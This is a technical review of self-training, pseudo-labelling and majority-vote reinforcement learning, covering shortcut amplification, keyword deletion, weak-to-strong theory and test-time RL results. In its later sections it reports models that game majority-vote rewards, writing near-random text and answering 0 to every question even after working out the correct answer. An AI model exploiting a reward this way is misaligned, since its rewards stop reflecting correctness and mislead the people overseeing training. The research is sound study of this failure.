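A confidence threshold should exclude a label like "café" for Marlow's if the model is less confident when the prefix is its only evidence. Dong, Wang and Shang (2023), in *Debiasing Made State-of-the-art*, found that this can fail when a cue in the text has determined the labels. They labelled documents with a keyword rule that put any text containing "windows" under computing, even a post about a car's power windows. (They call these keywords "seed words", which are unrelated to seed labels.) Between 11% and 32% of the keyword labels were wrong, depending on the dataset. They then trained BERT on the labels and used its confidence to try to pick out the correct ones.

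For comparison, they took the same documents and flipped correct labels at random. They matched the error rate in each class and the rate of confusion between every pair of classes, so the two sets of labels differed only in whether the errors were linked to the text. BERT's confidence was a good guide to which labels were correct when the errors were random, but a poor one when they came from keywords. BERT had learned the keywords and became confident about any document that contained one, so the car post looked as safe to keep as a real post about computers.

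Deleting the keywords from the documents before training largely solved the problem. On online discussion posts, training on all the keyword labels gave 80.1% accuracy. Training on only the correct ones, which Dong and colleagues identified using gold labels, gave 90.6%. Deleting the keywords and keeping the more confident half of the labels gave 86.4% without using gold labels. On *New York Times* articles sorted into 26 topics, deletion improved one measure of accuracy by up to about 40 points compared with selecting labels by ordinary confidence.

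They also found a method for cases where nobody knows which word is the cue, which is to delete most of the words at random. Suppose a document contains one keyword and n other words that indicate its true topic, and each word has a chance p of deletion. The chance that the keyword disappears and at least one useful word survives is

p · (1 − pⁿ)

For a short news item with 27 useful words, the best value of p is about 0.88, which gives an 85% chance of success. Longer documents allow a higher p and a better chance of success. In the experiments, random deletion worked about as well as deleting the keywords directly. When Dong and colleagues deleted words at random but always kept the keywords, the results were clearly worse, even though the documents differed by only a word or two. This suggests that the keywords caused much of the false confidence.

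Deletion did not significantly help X-Class, a method that labels documents by how similar their meaning is to each topic. A language model's labels may be more like those of X-Class than those of a keyword rule, because the model can rely on a tone or a type of sentence, which no single deletion removes. Deletion would still be easy in the café example, where the bank could strip off "PZ*".

At the start of this study, the labeller was separate from the model being trained, BERT. BERT then labelled more documents and trained on its own predictions for five rounds. The paper gives only the final scores, so it does not show whether the keywords' influence grew.

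Larger language models can also be overconfident when a shortcut is present. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, asked models whether one sentence follows from another and how confident they were. In some tests, they added an irrelevant true statement to the second sentence, such as "and green is not red". This does not change the correct answer, but it introduces a "not", which a model may associate with contradiction. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 54.3%. The models rarely stated confidence below 60%, and their confidence exceeded their accuracy by more on data with shortcuts than on ordinary data.

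Yuan and colleagues conclude that models become more confident when they follow a shortcut. The wider gap between confidence and accuracy does not prove this, because it would also appear if confidence stayed the same while accuracy fell. The distinction hardly matters for self-training, because a wrong label still passes the threshold if the model's confidence does not fall. The models stated their confidence as percentages in their responses, and these can differ from the probabilities that most thresholds use.

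There is less evidence that selection removes counterexamples in particular. The closest case is the tweet classifier in the previous section, whose pseudo-labels were skewed much like the bank's after it drops 100 shops. But Melnyk and colleagues did not examine which tweets they left out, so it is unclear whether those tweets would have corrected a shortcut.

### When a more common cue does no harm

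In the café example, one round raises the share of prefixed records labelled "café" from 80% to 88%. The model's reliance on the prefix may not rise steadily with that share. In experiments that varied how much of the training data contained a misleading pattern, reliance on the pattern did not rise steadily either.

Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, planted such patterns in either 10% or 90% of a training set. They trained three Llama models with several methods, including ordinary fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation, then tested them on more varied questions. The figures below are averages over the three models.

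| Pattern in the training data | Fine-tuning, 10% → 90% | Preference optimisation, 10% → 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct maths solutions contain certain common words | 55.1% → 56.7% | 77.5% → 78.1% |
| Correct maths answers lie between 1 and 5 | 53.8% → 64.3% | 78.7% → 77.9% |
| Correct answers about a text contain a date | 39.9% → 42.3% | 31.1% → 30.2% |
| Answers come only from the last 70% of the text | 43.9% → 32.0% | 30.5% → 30.1% |
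| The preferred response is always "no answer" | 46.5% → 10.8% | 30.9% → 28.4% |

With fine-tuning, accuracy fell sharply for two of these patterns and rose for the others, possibly because only some patterns are compatible with a correct answer. A model can include the word "the" in every solution and still get the sum right, but it can't answer a question if it always replies "no answer". A model that ignores the start of a text will miss any answer that appears there. This doesn't explain every result, since a model that guessed only numbers from 1 to 5 should have done badly, but accuracy on that task rose by more than ten points.

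The café prefix is closer to the harmful patterns, because following it gives the wrong label for every other kind of shop. Still, these experiments cannot show how much damage a rise from 80% to 88% would do. The change from 10% to 90% was far larger, and Shuieh and colleagues planted the patterns themselves instead of letting a model produce them through its own labels.

Preference optimisation lost much less accuracy than fine-tuning on the two harmful patterns, and it also did better in the product experiment. But it started from a lower accuracy on those tasks, about 31% compared with 44% to 47%, so it had less accuracy to lose.

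### The weight of a cue over several rounds

After each round, the bank could measure the influence of its prefix by giving the model the same records with and without "PZ*" and comparing the probability of "café". If the difference grew from round to round, the prefix would be turning into a rule. Measurements like this are hard to find for language models that train on their own pseudo-labels, so the full chain from a common prefix to a rule is partly inferred from separate studies of its steps. The closest measurements over several rounds concern two other cues, answer length and a person's gender.

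Length becomes a cue in preference training, where the label marks the better of two answers. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) used a model's own preferences as labels. The answers the model preferred were on average 1,031 characters longer than the ones it rejected. After a length penalty was subtracted from the scores, the preferred answers were on average 21 characters shorter. The paper argues that, without a penalty, each round reinforces long answers and makes the next round's answers longer, but this measurement shows only how much the labels favoured length at one point.

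*Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) tracked answer length over three rounds. Without a length penalty, answers grew rapidly, and by the third round they were about three times as long as GPT-4's. Many contained meaningless repetition. The model's win rate against other answers also rose quickly, but after a correction for length it was only 12%. A separate reward model provided the labels, so the growth shows a student adapting more and more to a teacher's bias rather than strengthening its own.

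The results on gender come closer to the café example, because gender can influence a prediction about something else. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) measured how much a model's success at identifying people's occupations from short biographies differed between men and women. This gap stayed at roughly 11 to 13 points when the model trained repeatedly on text written by people, but generally grew from round to round when it trained on synthetic text, so repeated training alone is unlikely to be responsible. The gap also began to grow before the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, dropped significantly.

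*Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks* (2025) found a similar trend even though every round combined 3,600 fresh, unbiased real examples with biased synthetic ones. Over the rounds, the model's predicted salaries rose for men and fell for women. Classification accuracy fell for all the demographic groups, including the majority. So adding unbiased examples does not necessarily stop a bias from growing if enough biased ones are added with them.

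The models in both of these studies trained on synthetic text, which can change in many ways at once, including its topics and style. Pseudo-labeling changes only the labels, so a model's reliance on a cue might grow more slowly or not at all. It can even fall, as in *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift* (2020), where classifiers that were accurate enough to begin with came to rely less on a misleading feature.

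## When self-training weakens a shortcut and when it does not

*Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift* proves that self-training can remove a shortcut completely, even when no gold label contradicts it. The proof covers a simplified classifier that starts out fairly accurate. The same mechanism can make a less accurate classifier rely on the shortcut more.

### The model behind the proof

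The proof assumes that the shortcut predicts the label in the labelled data but is independent of the true label in the unlabelled data. This could happen if the company's 200 seed labels came from a month when only unhappy customers used the "Ref:" form, while happy and unhappy customers were equally likely to use it in the rest of the archive.

The classifier gives each example a score:

score = w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂

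x₁ stands for the features that determine the true label (the signal), x₂ for the shortcut features, and w₁ and w₂ for their weights. The sign of the score decides the class, and its distance from zero is the model's confidence. In the unlabelled data, x₂ follows a bell curve centred on zero and is independent of both x₁ and the label. Self-training succeeds if it brings w₂ to zero.

The classifier trains first on the labelled data, then only on unlabelled data. At each step of this second stage, it labels every example, changes its weights slightly to reduce the average of exp(−|score|), and rescales them to a fixed length. This loss is low when predictions are confident, whether or not they are right. Without the rescaling, the model could reduce the loss just by making all its weights larger.

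### Why the shortcut loses weight

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the shortcut either adds 1 to the score or subtracts 1, with equal probability. Each example pushes the shortcut's weight up if the shortcut agrees with the pseudo-label and down if it disagrees. The strength of the push is exp(−|score|), so uncertain examples push harder.

| Score from the signal | Effect of the shortcut | Total score | Pseudo-label | Push on the shortcut's weight |
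|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | +1 | +3 | positive | up, 0.05 |
| +2 | −1 | +1 | positive | down, 0.37 |
| 0 | +1 | +1 | positive | up, 0.37 |
| 0 | −1 | −1 | negative | up, 0.37 |

In the first two rows, the signal is strong enough to determine the label by itself. The shortcut conflicts with that label in half of the examples, and those examples change the model's weights more because the model is less confident about them. As a result, the weight on the shortcut falls overall.

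In the last two rows, the signal contributes nothing, so the shortcut alone determines the pseudo-labels. They are therefore perfectly correlated with the shortcut, even though the true labels are not correlated with it. Even if there were a weak signal that contributed 0.5 instead of 0, the shortcut would still determine every pseudo-label, and both examples would still increase the shortcut's weight.

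The proof extends this reasoning to a shortcut that follows a bell curve. The loss has a sharp peak at a score of zero and is convex on either side. For an example far from zero, random variation from the shortcut raises the average loss, so training shrinks w₂. For an example near zero, the variation moves the score off the peak and lowers the loss, so training increases w₂. If the starting classifier is good enough, the examples far from zero outweigh those near it, and w₂ shrinks overall. The classifier still meets the proof's conditions after each step, so the same argument applies to the next step.

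### How good the starting classifier must be

The general theorem allows many signal features and several clusters of examples. The clusters must be well separated, and the scores within each must follow a smooth distribution with a single peak. The starting weights on the signal features must have at least half the length of the full weight vector, the shortcut must have only a small effect on the score, and the average loss on the unlabelled data must be low. Under these conditions, self-training brings w₂ as close to zero as desired. The theorem guarantees only that the final classifier hardly uses the shortcut, not that it is accurate.

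A second theorem covers the case where the signal is a single feature that is normally distributed within each class. Self-training then leads to the best possible classifier if the starting classifier is very accurate on the unlabelled data. If all the features have equal variance, the formula in the appendix sets this threshold at about 99.2% or higher. Such high accuracy is not always necessary, and self-training worked from much lower starting accuracies in the experiments.

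The condition on the shape of the scores is needed because self-training can go wrong even when the average loss is low. Examples that the model labels correctly with very high confidence barely affect the shortcut's weight, so a small group of examples it is unsure about can control that weight. The café example fails the requirement for a usable signal, because the model can only use the prefix to label a name like "PZ*MARLOWS".

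The experiments used pictures of digits and faces, with the same model labelling and training:

| Task | Shortcut in the labelled data | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten digits | Colour, linked to the digit with 95% probability | 82% | 91% |
| Ten digits | Colour, linked to the digit with 97% probability | 72% | 67% |
| Digits 0–4 or 5–9 | Colour | 94% | 96% |
| Men or women | Hair colour | 81% | 88% |

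A slightly stronger link between colour and digit was enough to make self-training harmful. The classifier in the second row scored 98% on data like its labelled data, where colour was still a good guide, so testing it only on such data would not have revealed the harm. These runs suggest that the turning point for this task is between 72% and 82%, but it may differ for other tasks. Heidarizadeh, Awad and colleagues also warn in *Confidence-Guided Self-Training for Domain Adaptation* that pseudo-labelling errors can accumulate over rounds, especially when the data change a lot.

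The face experiment is a case of aliased supervision. All the men in the labelled data were blond and none of the women were, so the 2,999 labels fit both a rule about hair colour and a rule about gender. Self-training still helped, which is encouraging, but the experiment isn't a clean test of the theorem because its set-up differed in two ways. The model kept training on the labelled faces alongside the unlabelled ones, and the unlabelled faces kept whatever link between hair colour and gender existed in the original collection.

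In the two-class task, self-training made the prediction depend less on colour and more on shape for 9,251 of 10,000 test digits, as the theory predicts. It corrected 349 predictions and introduced 86 new errors. In another experiment, on artificial data, 200 rounds of pseudo-labelling reduced the weights of two shortcut features from 0.33 to 0 and raised accuracy from 95.9% to 97.5%, the best possible. The confidence threshold in this run was very low, equivalent to about 52% confidence, so the result provides little evidence about the stricter thresholds that developers often use.

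### When a weaker model writes the labels

*Does Weak-to-Strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2026) studies a different arrangement, in which a weak teacher labels data once for a stronger student. The student can often outperform its teacher, which is called weak-to-strong generalisation. Because there is only one round of labelling, the results show how a student inherits a bias but not how a model amplifies its own.

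Their results depend on the minority group, which is the examples that do not fit the shortcut. If most cows in a set of photos stand in pastures and most camels in deserts, a camel in a pasture belongs to the minority. Liu and colleagues write ηℓ for the minority share in the teacher's gold-labelled data and ηu for the minority share in the unlabelled data that the teacher labels for the student. A share of 0.5 means the groups are balanced.

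They analysed a regression task, where the models predict a number. In the simplest case, the teacher and student represent the groups in unrelated ways, unlabelled data are plentiful and the test data are balanced. The student's gain over the teacher is then proportional to

b + D · [(½ − ηℓ)² − (ηu − ηℓ)²]

Here b is the number of features the teacher uses to represent the groups, and D measures how far apart the groups are in that representation. The b term is the student's advantage from representing the task more efficiently. The first square is the teacher's error from its skewed training data, and the second is the student's error from the mismatch between the two datasets.

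If ηu equals ηℓ, the second square is zero and the student always gains. The gain shrinks as the squared difference between the shares grows. With ηℓ at 0.4 and ηu at 0.1, the bracket is 0.01 − 0.09 = −0.08, so the student does worse than its teacher if D is more than 12.5 times b, however much unlabelled data it trains on.

The formula also implies that balanced unlabelled data can be a disadvantage. With a teacher trained at ηℓ = 0.1, the bracketed term is 0.16 if the unlabelled data have the same skew and zero if they are balanced. This is probably because balanced data contain more of the unusual examples that the teacher labels badly.

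Two features of the theory limit what we can conclude from it about self-training. First, the gain shrinks as the teacher and student become more alike, and if they represent the data identically, the full formula gives a gain of zero for every value of ηu. The student then reproduces the teacher's predictions, as in Takahashi's case of a model that trains on its own soft labels. Second, the teacher's bias in this theory comes from having too few gold labels. With unlimited gold labels the teacher would make no errors, whatever the minority share, which is not true of aliased supervision.

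### Tests on images and text

Liu and colleagues tested these predictions on four image datasets, with shortcuts such as the background behind a bird or whether a cat was indoors. They formed ten teacher-student pairs from five existing image models and trained only the final layer of each model. The results usually matched the predictions. With a balanced teacher, raising the minority share in the unlabelled data increased the average gain in accuracy in 36 of 40 combinations of pair and dataset. With a skewed teacher, balancing the unlabelled data reduced the average gain in 32 of 40.

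In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) had small language models rate the sentiment of Amazon reviews, then trained larger models on the ratings. The reviews came from people whose writing was not in the small models' training data. An 8-billion-parameter Llama student reached 68.6%, compared with 68.2% for its teacher and 72.2% for the same student trained on gold labels. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen student gained more, reaching 71.0% compared with its teacher's 66.3%. On distorted photographs, the student did worse than its teacher for 11 of 19 kinds of distortion. These results show that a change in the data can limit the student's gain, but they do not test the formula, because the reviews contained no planted shortcut.

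### Why the advice about balanced data conflicts

The self-training proof favours unlabelled data in which the shortcut is uninformative, and the paper recommends large, diverse collections. Liu and colleagues found that such data usually reduced the gain when the teacher was biased. Their assumptions differ in ways that can explain much of this:

| | Self-training proof | Teacher-student theory |
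|---|---|---|
| Who labels | The model itself, again after every step | A fixed teacher, once |
| Best unlabelled data | Shortcut independent of the true label | Usually a minority share close to the teacher's |
| Other main requirement | A starting classifier that depends little on the shortcut | A student that represents the data differently from the teacher |

A fixed teacher's mistakes on minority examples stay in the training set. In self-training, the model can correct them as the shortcut loses weight, which improves the next labels. But this depends on the starting classifier, and in the digit experiment that started at 72%, relabelling made matters worse. The two findings also measure different things, since a student with balanced data may still beat its teacher, but by less than it would have with skewed data.

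### Retraining on the student's confident examples

Liu and colleagues propose a remedy for cases where the minority shares differ. After the student has trained on all the pseudo-labels, they select the examples on which it is most confident and train it again on the teacher's labels for those examples. They also replace the ordinary loss with

(1 − Pᵏ)/k

where P is the probability the student gives to the pseudo-label and k is a setting between 0 and 1. This reduces the influence of labels that the student considers unlikely. With k at 0.7, a label that the student rates at 5% has about an eighth of its usual pull, while one rated at 95% keeps nearly all of it.

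The table gives the average improvement over ordinary training on the teacher's labels, as a percentage of the original accuracy. The worst group is the one on which the student is least accurate.

| Dataset | Balanced teacher, skewed unlabelled data: overall / worst group | Skewed teacher, balanced unlabelled data: overall / worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (birds and backgrounds) | 6.3% / 10.1% | 7.7% / 32.2% |
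| BFFHQ (age and gender) | 5.5% / 4.1% | 3.1% / 3.6% |
| BG-COCO (pets and backgrounds) | 10.5% / 11.8% | 4.5% / 3.7% |
| ImageNet-9 (objects and backgrounds) | 12.2% / not measured | 11.2% / not measured |

Overall accuracy improved in 67 of 70 comparisons, and the three exceptions all involved a skewed teacher. With a skewed teacher, selecting confident examples mattered more than using the new loss. Retraining on all the examples lowered accuracy by 2.7 to 5.1 percentage points, while going back to the ordinary loss lowered it by 1 point or less.

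This success came despite the danger that selecting confident examples favours the shortcut. With a skewed teacher, the confident examples came almost entirely from the majority group, so selection removed most of the exceptions to the shortcut. But the teacher had labelled nearly all the confident examples correctly, so its mistakes were mostly among the examples left out. Removing a minority example helps if its pseudo-label is wrong, because that label would have taught the student the shortcut.

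The effect is the opposite when the exceptions have correct labels. In the table of pushes above, a 95% confidence threshold would keep the example with a score of 3 and drop the one with a score of 1. The signal gives both the same label, but only the dropped example pushes the shortcut's weight down. Selection also fails if the model is confident in labels that come from the shortcut, as BERT was with keywords. Liu and colleagues retrained only once, so their results do not show whether repeated selection would leave too few exceptions.

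The remedy does not need anyone to mark the minority examples. However, Liu and colleagues chose the share of examples to keep and the value of k by trying several combinations, setting aside part of the balanced test data for validation where needed. A developer without such data would have to guess these settings and might gain less.

### What developers can check without gold labels

Developers can test a suspected cue, such as the bank's "Ref:" prefix, by removing it before self-training starts. If many pseudo-labels change, the cue is determining them, and self-training strengthens the shortcut. A large group of scores near zero without the cue suggests that the remaining signal is weak. Neither check can reveal a cue that nobody has thought of, and a confident score without the suspected cue may come from a second shortcut.

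It may also be possible to estimate when to stop self-training. Wu, Yang and Sun (2026), in *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts*, analysed linear regression with repeated self-training on fresh inputs each round. Random error shrank, but systematic error grew as the model gradually lost part of the signal, so total error fell and then rose. They derived a way to estimate the best stopping point from the data. No one has shown that this method works for language models or for shortcuts like "Ref:".

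Checking other conditions requires gold labels for examples from the unlabelled data. One is the accuracy of the starting classifier, as the digit classifier with scores of 98% and 72% illustrates. Another is whether the confident pseudo-labels are correct on examples where the shortcut gives the wrong label.

Developers can measure the minority share in the seed labels by counting exceptions to a known cue, but they cannot use pseudo-labels to do the same in the archive. If the model follows the "Ref:" rule, it will label the whole archive by that rule, and the archive will appear to contain no exceptions.

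The company can use a small sample of gold labels to test whether the cue is independent of the true label. It could label 100 archived messages that contain "Ref:" and 100 that don't, then compare the share of complaints in each group. If both shares are near one half, the margin of error on the difference is about 14 percentage points, so the comparison would detect a strong link but could miss a weak one.

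## When the majority answer becomes the training label

Most of the classifiers discussed so far made one prediction per example. A majority-vote label combines many answers from the same model, and it is often more accurate than a single answer because scattered mistakes rarely produce the same wrong answer. But training on this label also rewards the model for agreeing with itself, which can reinforce a mistake that most of the answers share. In most of this research, the same model produces the labels and trains on them, and several groups measured the reinforcement directly by tracking the model throughout training.

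### How test-time reinforcement learning works

In test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), a model generates 64 answers to each question, and the most common one becomes the label. The model then trains on 32 of those answers, with a reward of 1 for each that matches the label and 0 for the rest. The training algorithm that Zuo and colleagues use makes answers more likely if their reward is above the average for that question, and less likely otherwise. The updated model then generates the answers that determine the labels for the next batch.

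Suppose 20 of the 32 answers match the label. The average reward is 0.625, so each matching answer gets an upward push of 0.375 and each of the others a downward push of 0.625 (the algorithm then rescales both). If all 32 match, every reward equals the average and no answer gets a push. Training on a question therefore stops once the model always gives the same answer, whether or not that answer is right.

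Zuo and colleagues trained twelve models using majority answers as labels, and scores rose in 40 of 42 combinations of model and benchmark. Training one mathematics model on one benchmark also improved its scores on others, so it hadn't just settled on answers to particular questions.

### What voting does to accuracy

Take a question with two possible answers, and suppose the model is right with probability p each time. A vote of three is right if all three answers are right or exactly two are:

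p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If each of three independent answers has a 60% chance of being right, the majority answer is right with probability 0.216 + 0.432, or 64.8%. If each has a 40% chance, the probability is 0.064 + 0.288, or 35.2%. Voting therefore makes a model that is usually right more accurate and a model that is usually wrong less accurate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the general formula for any number of independent answers. With 101 answers, the majority is right about 98% of the time if each answer has a 60% chance of being right, and about 2% of the time if each has a 40% chance.

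Now suppose that training brings the model's single answers up, or down, to the accuracy of the vote, and that the next vote starts from there:

| Rounds of training | Starts at 60% | Starts at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 40.0% |
| 1 | 64.8% | 35.2% |
| 2 | 71.6% | 28.4% |
| 3 | 80.3% | 19.7% |
| 4 | 89.9% | 10.1% |

After four rounds, both models give their most common answer about 90% of the time. A developer who saw only how often the answers agree could not tell the two models apart.

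When a question has more than two possible answers, the correct one can win with less than half of the votes. A model that is right 30% of the time will still produce the correct label if its mistakes are spread over dozens of different answers, but it will usually produce an incorrect label if 40% of its answers are the same wrong one.

This arithmetic suggests a ceiling on accuracy across a whole set of questions. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right on each of 70 questions and a 40% chance on each of another 30. Its average accuracy is 54%. If training made the model always give its most common answer to each question, accuracy would rise to 70% and stop there, because the model would now get the other 30 questions wrong every time.

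### Sampling error and a wrong favourite

More answers make a vote less likely to go wrong by chance, but they don't help when the model's favourite answer is itself wrong. Wang and colleagues put this distinction into a formula for questions with two possible answers. Let V be the chance that the winner of a vote differs from the model's true favourite. The label is then wrong with probability

- V, if the favourite is right
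- 1 − V, if the favourite is wrong

They show that V shrinks exponentially as the number of answers m grows:

V ≤ exp(−2m(p − ½)²)

If p is 60%, the bound on the chance of a wrong label is 0.28 with 64 answers and 0.006 with 256. If p is 40%, the same bounds apply to the chance of a right label, so 256 answers nearly guarantee a wrong one. Wang and colleagues tested 16, 32 and 64 answers per question and found that larger votes made both the labels and the training steadier, as the formula predicts.

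The size of the majority indicates only how likely it is that sampling error decided the answer. A narrow win might be reversed in another sample, which is why *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) warns that relying on votes alone can amplify noise when the consensus is weak. A large majority rules out sampling error but may still be wrong, and detecting that requires outside evidence, such as a calculation by a tool or a few gold labels. Any labelling rule that rewards agreement has a similar limitation, including rules that require a model's labels to be logically consistent.

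### When agreement rises and accuracy falls

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO, a set of 17,398 math problems, and tested it on three separate sets of competition problems. With majority-vote labels, accuracy at first rose about as quickly as with gold labels. It peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps, at about twice its starting level, and then fell sharply, while the model trained on gold labels continued to improve.

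The reward jumped just as accuracy fell. By then the model was writing an almost random string of tokens followed by the same final answer to almost every question. This earns the highest possible reward because every sampled answer matches the majority answer. Training on an easier set of 12,000 problems delayed the decline. Peak accuracy matched that of gold-label training, but accuracy collapsed when training went beyond two passes through the data.

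Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, printed two outputs from a model that had collapsed in this way. They had trained Qwen2.5-3B on 1,024 science questions with majority-vote rewards. Accuracy rose for a time and collapsed after 500 steps. At step 846, they gave the model one question about the amount of sucrose in a solution and another about the top speed of a wheel. It still worked out the correct answer to each, 68.4 grams for the sucrose, but then wrote 0 as its final answer to both. Each output earned the full reward of 1, because all the other attempts also ended in 0. Rahman and colleagues report that the model answered this way whatever the question. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, had already pointed out that a model could exploit a majority vote by answering 0 to every mathematics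 problem.

In both of these experiments, accuracy rose before it fell. Wang and colleagues recorded a run in which nearly all the labels were wrong from start to finish. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the 30 problems of the AIME 2025 competition, where its initial accuracy was 0.8%. The share of answers that agreed climbed towards 100%, while accuracy fell to zero. The model had very little accuracy to lose, so the more informative result is the rise in agreement, which shows that a model's answers can become almost unanimous even if few of its labels were ever correct.

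Training on votes can also stall without collapsing. Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *From the Inside Out*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on the AIME 2024 problems and found that agreement rose much faster with majority votes than with gold labels. Once agreement had reached its limit, at around step 125, accuracy levelled off too. They also compared the final scores on three tests:

| Test | Before training | Majority-vote labels | Gold labels | Share of the gold-label gain |
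|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 7.5% | 22.1% | 62.7% | 26% |
| AMC | 33.1% | 52.3% | 82.6% | 39% |
| MATH-500 | 59.1% | 80.4% | 90.8% | 67% |

The model trained on the test questions in both cases, so the gold-label scores partly reflect memorised answers and overstate what gold labels would achieve on new problems. Still, voting recovered much more of the gain on tests where the model started with higher accuracy.

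### Why wrong votes can still produce useful updates

The 70% ceiling in the earlier example is too low. When Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, the accuracy of its majority vote rose from 66.4% to 85.2%. The majority answer must have become correct on many questions that the model had usually got wrong, even though the model was never given the correct answers.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain this by looking at whole batches of questions. Each question in a batch produces a gradient for the same set of weights, and the algorithm adds these gradients together to update the model. In their measurements, nearly all the change in the model's output on a question came from the other questions, and less than 1% came from that question's own gradient.

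A wrong label therefore does little damage by itself, and the combined effect of many wrong labels depends on whether they push the model in the same direction. Suppose a batch has 200 questions, and with correct labels each would push the model by 1 in a shared direction, such as towards more careful algebra, for a useful total of 200. Sixty of the labels are wrong, and each adds an unwanted push of 5. If the unwanted pushes point in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel, and their sum has a length of about 5 × √60, or 39. If they all point the same way, they add up to 300, which is more than the useful total.

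Larger batches help only when the label errors are unrelated to each other. Doubling the batch size doubles the useful part of the summed gradient but multiplies unrelated errors by only about 1.4, while errors that push the gradient in a shared direction also double.

To test this, Wilson and colleagues rewarded the same sampled answers once using gold labels and once using majority votes, then compared the resulting updates. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for updates in the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones and negative for opposed ones. For a single question, the average similarity was only 0.5 to 0.6. It rose as they added questions, and after they corrected for the limited number of questions, it was about 1 for all five models.

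They then created errors of different kinds to see which ones changed the direction. These results are for Qwen3-1.7B:

| Source of the rewards | Rewards that differ from gold | Similarity to the gold-label update |
|---|---|---|
| Gold rewards, some reversed at random | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| Gold rewards, some reversed by a rule about length | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| The same rule, applied to more answers | 31.4% | −0.13 |
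| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |

(The value of 1.01 is an estimate, and the true similarity cannot exceed 1.) The rule reversed the rewards of the longest correct answers and the shortest wrong ones, so it gave every question the same bias towards short answers. A fifth of the rewards were wrong in both cases, but the random errors left the direction of the average update intact, while the systematic errors from the rule nearly destroyed it. Reversing a share r of the rewards at random multiplies the average update by 1 − 2r, the same factor that shrank the margins of a classifier trained on noisy labels.

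The majority vote's errors behaved like the random ones. In one batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, but the combined update still made a correct answer more likely on 82% of them. Wilson and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 20 steps and tested it on 134 hard problems that were not in its training set. The majority answer was wrong on 66 of these before training and became correct on 13 of those after training. Resampling the original model's answers would have corrected about a third as many by chance.

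An experiment by Rahman and colleagues supports the same conclusion with far more wrong labels. They replaced some of the gold answers with the wrong answer that the starting model gave most often, which is the label a wrong majority would produce. On mathematics and science, Qwen models kept their gains with up to 70% of the labels replaced, while Llama models did worse once half were wrong. These labels stayed fixed during training, so they could not get worse as the model changed. The Qwen results may also be unusually favourable, since Wilson and colleagues cite evidence that Qwen models improve even when rewards are unrelated to correctness.

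### How far the batch explanation reaches

Wilson and colleagues' comparison leaves out questions on which all the sampled answers were wrong. Gold labels provide no training signal on these questions because every answer gets the same reward, 0. A majority vote can still select one of the wrong answers and reward it. This matters little when a model solves most problems at least occasionally, but a 1.5-billion-parameter model gets all its sampled answers wrong on almost every AIME 2025 question.

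Their training runs were also short, at 20 steps, while Shafayat and colleagues' model took 400 to 600 steps to reach its peak. Both groups agree that majority votes work well early in training. Even within those 20 steps, the two kinds of label had different effects. On MATH-500, the accuracy of single answers rose by similar amounts, 23.7 points with majority votes and 26.2 points with gold labels. But the accuracy of a vote over 64 answers rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority votes and to 84.5% with gold labels. Most of the benefit of training on majority votes came from the model giving the answer it already favoured more often.

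There were also early signs of drift. In the majority-vote run, the average reward exceeded true accuracy by 9 points at the start and by 15 points later, while the gap hardly changed in the gold-label run. The errors of different steps also tended slightly to point in the same direction. Wilson and colleagues measured this over only nine steps, but errors that share a direction do not cancel out, however long training continues.

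The answer 0 could be the extreme case of a shared error. On hard questions the votes scatter, so a common guess like 0 may win with only a few of them. Each time it wins, training makes 0 more likely on that question and, because the weights are shared, probably on others too. It then gets more votes and becomes the label for more questions, which reinforces it further. This would explain how early gains could be followed by collapse, but it is an inference, because nobody has measured the direction of the errors during a collapse.

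### What seems to separate gain from collapse

Wang and colleagues trained five models with TTRL on six benchmarks and reported the final accuracy, not the best along the way. Accuracy rose in 23 of the 30 combinations, fell in four and collapsed in three. Three of the benchmarks show the pattern:

| Model | AMC | AIME 2025 | MMLU-Pro mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 18.5% → 29.9% | 0.3% → collapse | 43.5% → collapse |
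| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 22.0% → 33.6% | 0.8% → collapse | 39.5% → 10.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 34.3% → 44.8% | 2.4% → 3.3% | 53.6% → 46.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 46.8% → 53.7% | 8.0% → 15.2% | 55.2% → 65.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.1% → 52.7% | 6.1% → 17.4% | 72.4% → 76.1% |

Within each benchmark, the models that lost accuracy were the ones that started lowest. But no single starting accuracy separated gains from losses across benchmarks. Llama started at 18.5% on AMC and improved, while Qwen2.5-3B started at 53.6% on MMLU-Pro and got worse.

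One possible reason is that MMLU-Pro is multiple choice. Wrong answers are limited to a few options, so they can match more easily than wrong answers to an open question. Another possible reason is the amount of training, since the settings Wang and colleagues list imply that each model trained on about 3,400 batches of MMLU-Pro questions and only about 400 batches of AMC questions. But the amount of training cannot be the whole explanation, because two models improved on MMLU-Pro with the same amount.

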